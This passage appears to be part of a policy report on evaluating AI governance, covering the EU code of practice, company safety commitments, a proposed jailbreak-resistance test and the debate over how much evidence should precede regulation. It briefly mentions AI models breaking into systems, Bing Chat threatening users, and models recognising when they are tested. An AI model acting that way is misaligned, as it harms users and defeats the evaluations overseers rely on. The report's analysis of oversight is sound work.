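The companies' lobbying may have led the drafters to remove the indicators, but the evidence is limited. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, shows that Microsoft sent its paper to the economy ministry on 10 February, a month before the third draft, which is consistent with that explanation. But the joint paper contained a request to remove particular indicators, and the drafters removed every indicator, probably in part because they wanted a shorter text.

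The industry still objected after the indicators were removed. A policy manager at the tech lobby group CCIA told Euronews (2025) that "serious issues remain" in the third draft. In April, Microsoft asked in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that near-miss reporting become voluntary, because the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents. That change would have deprived evaluators of some of their most plentiful evidence. When the final code appeared in July, CCIA Europe still called it a disproportionate burden in *AI Act* (2025).

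Critics on the other side were mainly concerned about which risks the code covered. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act complained that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The civil liberties group CDT argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing EU laws would not fill the gap. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) warned that the draft weakened transparency.

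Making an assessment optional also makes evaluation harder. If a company reports nothing about discrimination, an evaluator can't tell whether the company found no problem or never looked. Researchers had the same difficulty with New York City's law on hiring algorithms.

On balance, removing the 49 indicators weakened the code less than one might expect from their number, because most would have measured paperwork and working hours. But the drafters could have kept the few that measured outcomes. Even imperfect figures, collected in the same way from every signatory in 2025, would have given later evaluators a baseline.

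### What signatories report now

The final code's objectives, set out on a website run by drafting vice-chair Zacherl, are harder to evaluate than its drafting history might suggest. The overarching objective combines improving the internal market, widening the use of trustworthy AI, ensuring a high level of protection and supporting innovation. The first specific objective is to serve as a guide for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act, which the code arguably did as soon as it was published.

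Signatories with the most powerful models send the AI Office their framework and, by the time they release a model, a report on its risks and safeguards. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also file a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish only summaries of the frameworks and model reports, and only when the summaries are needed to assess or reduce risk.

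An evaluator could learn a great deal from these documents, but each company describes its work in its own way. Without common indicators, the AI Office would have to extract comparable figures from long texts. The law firm Latham & Watkins also points out that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Companies' incident totals may therefore not be comparable.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on 2 August 2026. The information requests it sent later that month would be more useful for evaluation if the office asked signatories and non-signatories the same questions and requested answers in the same format.

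### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers outside government have tried to supply the missing measurements by scoring companies. The most systematic attempt covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The companies promised to ensure that products were safe before release, protect their models from theft and earn the public's trust.

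In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues turned each commitment into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with good security may keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, so the lowest scores are also among the hardest to interpret. A company could resolve the doubt by publishing an outside auditor's conclusion, without revealing anything useful to a thief.

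Another problem is that companies with the same score may have promised different things, because the wording of the commitments changed. The first seven companies signed in July 2023, when the promises covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company whose models were a year behind could have kept these promises by doing nothing. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

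The commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 are easier to track. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. By the end of 2025, METR's list of published frameworks covered 12 companies. Some of the other eight may have thought none of their models was dangerous enough to need one.

The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish safety frameworks. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first ones in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or as the Paris summit opened, and this timing is hard to explain without the deadline. But a tracker that only counts published frameworks doesn't distinguish strict ones from weak ones.

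The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index goes further by asking a panel of experts to grade companies. The December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI had received a C in July, but the institute had since changed some indicators, and such a small rise could easily come from the scoring. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so sceptics may want to see whether another panel would give similar grades.

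All these scores depend heavily on disclosure. A company can go from zero to full marks by publishing a security policy it has had for five years, and it keeps those marks if it later stops following the policy without saying so. Scores still put pressure on companies to publish, which gives evaluators more to work with, but they are not evidence of lower risk.

Researchers could test whether companies' disclosures are a good guide to their practices by having auditors assess the same companies confidentially and comparing the audit scores with the disclosure scores. The correlation would have to be about 0.5 with 16 companies, or about 0.7 with the eight in the AI Safety Index, to be unlikely to have arisen by chance.

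### What companies would have done anyway

Even a confidential audit showing that a company keeps all its promises would not show whether the promises changed its behavior, because companies often promise what they already do. It is similarly unclear whether the White House Accord of 2026 made a difference, since several of its signatories had safety teams and outside testers before they signed.

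The simplest remedy is a dated record of what a company already does when it signs a code. For each measure, the company would state whether it already follows it, since when, and which document proves this. Suppose a code has 30 measures and a company already follows 24 when it signs. If it follows all 30 two years later, the code can have added at most six.

The code might also have stopped the company from abandoning some of the other 24. Recent changes to safety frameworks show that this could well happen. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its stricter security standard had to protect against, about a week before it first applied that standard to a model. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause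 when its safeguards fell behind, and introduced a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

Some of these changes may be sensible. If only one company keeps a pledge, a less careful rival could take the lead, and regular risk reports may give outsiders more to check than a pause that never happens. The changes also mean that evaluators need to record the practices companies abandon as well as those they adopt. If signatories abandon two of their 24 existing practices and similar non-signatories abandon eight, the code's main benefit may have been to keep signatories from abandoning more.

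Comparing signatories with non-signatories is difficult, however, because companies choose whether to sign. Meta refused to sign the EU code and may differ from the signatories in many other ways. It must still obey the AI Act, so comparing it with them could show only what the code adds to the law.

xAI offers a slightly better comparison because it signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. An evaluator could check whether its safety practices kept pace with those of full signatories while its copyright practices fell behind. If xAI was equally far behind on both before and after signing, its signature probably changed little. This is one company, so the result would be a clue and no more.

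Evaluators can also learn from voluntary commitments that become binding. California's transparency law now penalises large developers that break their published frameworks. An evaluator could compare each company's last voluntary framework with its first binding one, sentence by sentence. If "we will" became "we may" in the months before the law took effect, the company had probably promised more than it was willing to be held to. If the wording stayed the same but the company began to keep better records of its decisions, the law probably strengthened the commitment.

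An evaluator can learn from withdrawn commitments in a similar way. If Anthropic's pledge to pause had been holding it back, the company should have moved faster after withdrawing the pledge in February 2026. For instance, it might have begun training runs before the safeguards for them were ready, or released models sooner after safety testing ended. Dated internal records would show whether this happened. If nothing changed, the pledge may never have had an effect, or the new laws and the company's concern for its reputation may have replaced it as constraints.

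### One commitment, rewritten

The EU code's promise on safeguards is a good candidate for a redraft because it never had an indicator, even in the second draft. Signatories promise to use appropriate safeguards that are robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Nobody can say what result would break this promise, because "appropriate" and "enough" have no agreed measure.

An evaluable version might read: "One year after signing, outside testers will need at least twice as long to jailbreak our newest model into helping with biological weapons as they need for the model we were selling on the day we signed."

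| Element | In the redrafted commitment |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Average hours until testers who have never attacked the model find a jailbreak that works on a whole class of dangerous requests |
| Baseline | The same measure for the model on sale on the day of signing, which the company keeps in a sealed copy with its original safeguards |
| Data source | Timed logs from a safety institute or from testers whom the AI Office appoints and pays |
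| Figure to read with it | Share of legitimate biology questions that the model refuses |
| Result that counts as failure | Across all signatories, new models take less than 1.5 times as long to break as old ones |

Testers get faster with practice, so they should attack the old and new models in the same weeks. Measuring the refusal rate guards against gaming, because a company could make jailbreaks harder by having its model refuse almost every biology question.

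The threshold for failure is a ratio of 1.5, below the promised doubling, because the results will be noisy. Suppose eight companies sign, and four testers attack each company's old model while four others attack its new one. Assume that testers continue until they succeed and that their chance of success is the same in every hour. The evaluator divides the average time to break each new model by the average for the old one, then takes the geometric mean of the eight ratios. If the safeguards had not improved at all, that mean would still exceed 1.5 about 6 percent of the time. If they had become twice as hard to break, it would fall below 1.5 about 14 percent of the time.

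The results for a single company would be much less reliable. With four attacks on each model, a company that had doubled the time needed would appear to have got worse in about 17 percent of cases. The figures are therefore suitable for judging the commitment but not for fining a company.

The testing would take a modest amount of work. If attacks on old models took six hours on average, about as long as UK AISI's testers needed with GPT-5.5, and attacks on new ones took twelve, the 64 attacks would take 32 × 6 + 32 × 12 = 576 hours, or about 14 working weeks for one person. If safeguards took hundreds of hours to break, the testing would take longer, and the testers would need a time limit and a method that allows for unfinished attacks.

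Passing would not prove that the code caused the improvement, since safeguards might have improved at the same rate without it. To check this, testers could also attack the model each company had a year before signing. If the time needed for a successful attack had already doubled in that year, a second doubling would look like an existing trend continuing. Testers should also run the same tests on models from companies that did not sign.

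The redraft covers one risk, and it doesn't suit models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. It does meet Microsoft's request for measures that are "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive". Companies could choose their own safeguards and spend however many engineering hours they needed on them.

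## How much evidence to require before acting

The redrafted promise on jailbreaks would produce evidence within a year, but a government first has to decide whether it knows enough to ask for that promise. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier developers to write and follow safety plans. Newsom said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

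The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### The case for waiting

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told a US Senate forum in 2023 that predictions of doom often came with "minimal or no data" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*). In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argued that governments should add to existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the danger AI adds to what people could already do, for instance with a search engine.

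Casado points to false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models were then in use for years with little visible effect on security. Casado also saw no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US election. Decades of policy already cover computer systems, and some past proposals, such as building backdoors into phones, might have weakened security.

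Others doubt that anyone can estimate the risks at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that, for advanced AI, "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thinks the dangers are real but makes a political argument for patience. He observes that early rules impose burdens at once, while their benefits come later and few people notice them. Vivid warnings that don't come true also make officials less willing to believe later ones, which Leicht thinks happened with AI and engineered pathogens. A failed bill leaves behind opponents who know each other and know which attacks work. Leicht would have spent the early years building up safety institutes, but concedes that the argument for patience is less persuasive if dangerous AI arrives suddenly, with no smaller accidents beforehand.

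Bad rules can also be hard to remove. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser call the choice between acting and waiting a fallacy, because governments can revise their rules. But they admit that in practice rules "are more likely to persist than to be revisited".

Part of this case is now out of date, because companies have since found criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks, and some have disclosed break-ins by their own models. The evidence on engineered epidemics, however, still consists mainly of tests, trials and forecasts. Casado also doesn't specify how much understanding of marginal risk would be enough, so a sceptic could always ask for more.

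### The case against a high standard of proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to publish. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster.

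Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to "take no action" on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The researchers print both statements beside one from a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which.

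The resemblance is a reason to check who is making the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong this time. Tobacco companies were drowning out independent research that linked smoking to lung cancer, and no comparable body of research exists on AI catastrophes. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the same history in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested around the time of the veto, but they say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives.

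Some AI executives stress the dangers of their own products, so critics suspect they want rules that keep rivals out. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The survey shows that concern extends well beyond the companies, but it doesn't measure the risk itself.

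The California report also accepts evidence other than observed harm. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. Waiting for more evidence can close off options. In 1988, a student's program spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had already identified the kind of weaknesses it exploited, but these persisted because the internet's basic design was by then hard to change.

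### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

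They propose 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up AI institutes and register frontier models. Developers would document:

- each model's intended behaviour and basic facts such as its size
- their own risk assessments and those of independent outsiders
- their plans for reducing risks, and what they observe after release
- their security, their computing power and their procedures for shutting a model down

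The public would get redacted versions of these documents, regulators would get the full versions, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its rivals. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and report incidents.

The researchers checked how far seven jurisdictions had met these goals by February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Goals fully met | Goals partly met | Notes |
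|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 9 | 5 | |
| China | 3 | 7 | One of the seven was only a proposal |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | |
| United States | 1 | 2 | Both partial ones were only proposals |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | All six were only proposals |

The American row covers federal policy, so it would not reflect later state laws such as California's SB 53, which is also meant to generate evidence. The scores measure what the rules require, not what anyone has learned from them. For example, New York City's process rule on hiring algorithms left the city unable to say how many employers were complying.

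The goals may also conflict. Lawyers already advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against the companies in court. Casper and colleagues want to overcome this by making documentation compulsory. But if courts can use the documents, engineers may write less frankly, as they may in incident reports that can lead to fines.

Rishi Bommasani has co-written influential statements on both halves of the dilemma. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) says that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues called its milestones unworkably vague and complained that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies.

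In July 2025 a largely overlapping group of 20 scholars published a paper in the journal *Science* with a different emphasis. As Bommasani explains in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), they wanted governments to speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it would not paralyse them. They propose several mechanisms:

- Governments encourage testing before release, including by outsiders, who publish how much time and access they had.
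- Large developers disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials.
- Somebody monitors harm after release, with clear rules on who reports what to whom.
- Researchers who test models in good faith get legal protection, since breaking a model's safeguards usually violates its terms of service.
- Governments strengthen defences that would help even without AI, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials.
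- Scientists get a formal process for establishing what they agree on.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly asks policymakers for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". Both camps want disclosure, outside testing and incident reports now, and they differ mainly on how much proof a costly restriction needs.

However, most of these proposals would produce evidence about AI's risks. None of the 15 goals requires a baseline, a comparison group or a date for reviewing the rules, so a government could meet all 15 and still not know whether its policy had made anyone safer.

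### Three demands that people run together

Someone who calls for "evidence-based" policy may be asking for any of three things. Take a rule that developers must wait six weeks before releasing a model so that outsiders can test it.

| Demand | What would meet it | When officials could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the risk exists | Incidents, trials or forecasts showing that an untested release could do serious harm | Partly now, but for the rarest harms perhaps never |
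| Evidence that the policy works | A comparison showing that models released after the wait have fewer dangerous flaws | Usually only after a government has tried it |
| A design that lets its effect be found out | A baseline, a comparison, access to data and a review date | Before the rule starts |

Requiring proof that a policy works before anyone may try it is circular, unless the proof can come from a pilot or another country. Even then, the results may not carry over to a new setting. London copied Oklahoma City's smoke alarm scheme, for example, but did not get the same results.

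Officials can require an evaluable design before anyone has proved that the danger is real or that the remedy works, while experts still disagree about both. The design is also most useful then, because an evaluation adds little when everyone already knows what a policy does.

This independence has two limits. First, somebody has to say which harm the policy should reduce, or evaluators won't know what to measure. Second, a good evaluation design is not a reason to adopt a policy, since even a pointless policy can be evaluated rigorously.

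How strong the reason for a policy must be depends on what the policy would cost and whether officials could undo it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends justifying the required evidence by how severe an error would be, whether it could be reversed and what the alternatives are. These seem a better guide than whether a rule concerns process or substance, because a process rule such as a six-week wait could cost a developer far more than a substantive ban on a feature that hardly anyone uses.

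### A decision with numbers

Suppose the six-week wait costs companies and their customers $100 million a year. The risk has a 60 percent chance of being real and, if it is, the rule has a 50 percent chance of working. The rule therefore has a 30 percent chance (0.6 × 0.5) of doing any good. If it does, it prevents $300 million of harm a year. The government compares three choices over ten years with never acting, which it values at zero.

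**Acting without a review.** The rule stays for ten years whether or not it helps:

10 × (0.3 × 300 − 100) = −$100 million

**Acting with a review after three years.** The review costs $20 million and reveals whether the rule does any good. If it doesn't, parliament repeals it:

3 × (0.3 × 300 − 100) + 7 × 0.3 × (300 − 100) − 20 = +$370 million

**Waiting.** Three years of research establish whether the risk is real, but not whether the rule works. If the risk is real, the government then adopts the rule for the remaining seven years:

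0.6 × 7 × (0.5 × 300 − 100) = +$210 million

Acting now with a review ranks first because it lets the government discover a failure and stop paying for it. A government that waits could also schedule a review three years after it acts, but it would gain $318 million, still less than the $370 million from acting now with a review.

Several changes would reverse that order. If companies also had to spend more than $130 million upfront that they could never recover, the best choice would be to wait and then act with a review, because waiting would avoid that expense whenever the risk proved unreal. If parliament kept failed rules more than about a third of the time, acting now with a review would be worth less than waiting and then acting without one. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's remark about persistent rules therefore matters a good deal. An expiry clause is one way to keep failed rules from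 persisting.

The $210 million estimate for waiting depends on three years of research settling whether the risk is real. If developers keep what they know to themselves, the government may learn nothing in that time, and waiting would then be worth zero.

Irreversible harm changes the results most. Suppose that, if the risk is real, there is also a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, which the rule prevents if it works. That adds $1 billion a year to the expected benefit of a working rule. The table shows the results with and without this disaster, and with a review that reaches the wrong conclusion a fifth of the time.

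| Choice (gain in $ millions) | No disaster, perfect review | No disaster, review right 80% of the time | Disaster possible, perfect review | Disaster possible, review right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait three years, then act if the risk is real | 210 | 210 | 2,310 | 2,310 |
| Act without a review | −100 | −100 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Act, and repeal if the review is unfavourable | 370 | 188 | 3,370 | 2,768 |

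If the chance of a disaster is above roughly 1 in 300 a year, even acting without a review is better than waiting for the three years of research, because the rule would come too late to prevent a disaster during those years.

The last column counts against reviews. A fallible review sometimes ends a rule that works, and here that mistake costs more than the review saves. After an unfavourable result, there would still be about a 10 percent chance that the rule worked. The rule's expected benefit would then be about $126 million a year against a cost of $100 million. Parliament should therefore keep the rule even after an unfavourable result, so the review can't change the decision and isn't worth paying for.

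All these figures are invented, and a sceptic could fairly object that the result depends mostly on the 1 percent, since forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk differed widely. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends asking whether the same action is justified under each credible possibility. Acting with a review is at most $132 million worse than the best choice in any column, compared with up to $470 million for acting without a review and up to $1,060 million for waiting.

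### Objections to making evaluability a requirement

If every AI bill needed an evaluable design, legislators might favour policies whose effects are easy to measure. For example, developers can fairly easily train a model not to express open prejudice while subtler biases remain in how it describes people, so a law judged only on openly prejudiced answers would look successful. The rule could instead require a credible way of finding out whether the policy worked, such as process tracing or a panel of forecasters, and a list of the effects that nobody can measure. This won't fully remove the preference for measurable policies, because measured costs will still attract more attention than unmeasured benefits.

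There is normally time for both an evaluability assessment and a baseline. An assessment usually takes days or weeks, while a commentator in Transformer imagines legislation taking 24 months after a model crosses a danger threshold. In an emergency, such as a model helping attackers shut down hospitals this week, officials should act at once and accept a poor baseline.

Collecting the data also burdens companies. Under EU law, a measure's burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that work on evidence-based policy has not settled how much model testing this principle allows. The same uncertainty would apply to a demand for years of internal logs.

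A more political worry is that opponents could use the requirement to stall, by asking for a longer baseline instead of more proof of risk. Legislators can limit this by giving assessors a deadline, letting the bill proceed if they miss it, and barring courts from striking down a law because its evaluation plan is weak. They can also hold those who want to wait to the same standard, by asking them what finding would end the wait and who will look for it.

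"If-then" commitments set out in advance which safeguards must follow if a model shows a certain ability. The 2024 statement by Bommasani and colleagues includes a similar blueprint that matches possible conditions to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, and a company can loosen its commitments as easily as a parliament can extend its own deadlines.

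Finally, no review can show that a rule prevented a catastrophe that would have happened at most once. The Transformer commentator notes that ideally there will never be evidence of such disasters. Evaluators can still check the earlier steps in how a rule is meant to work, but whether those steps lower the risk of catastrophe remains a matter of judgement. The worked example suggests that an unfavourable review should not automatically end a rule meant to prevent catastrophe.

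Sceptics can fairly object that no result would then ever count against the rule. Legislators could partly address this objection by naming evidence about the danger that would end the rule, such as several large laboratory trials in which novices using unprotected models did no better than novices using the internet. Even then, anyone who imagines a large enough loss can justify keeping the rule because a tiny probability of that loss remains. A legislature that keeps the rule for this reason is using it as insurance against an unlikely disaster, and should tell the public what burdens it imposes.
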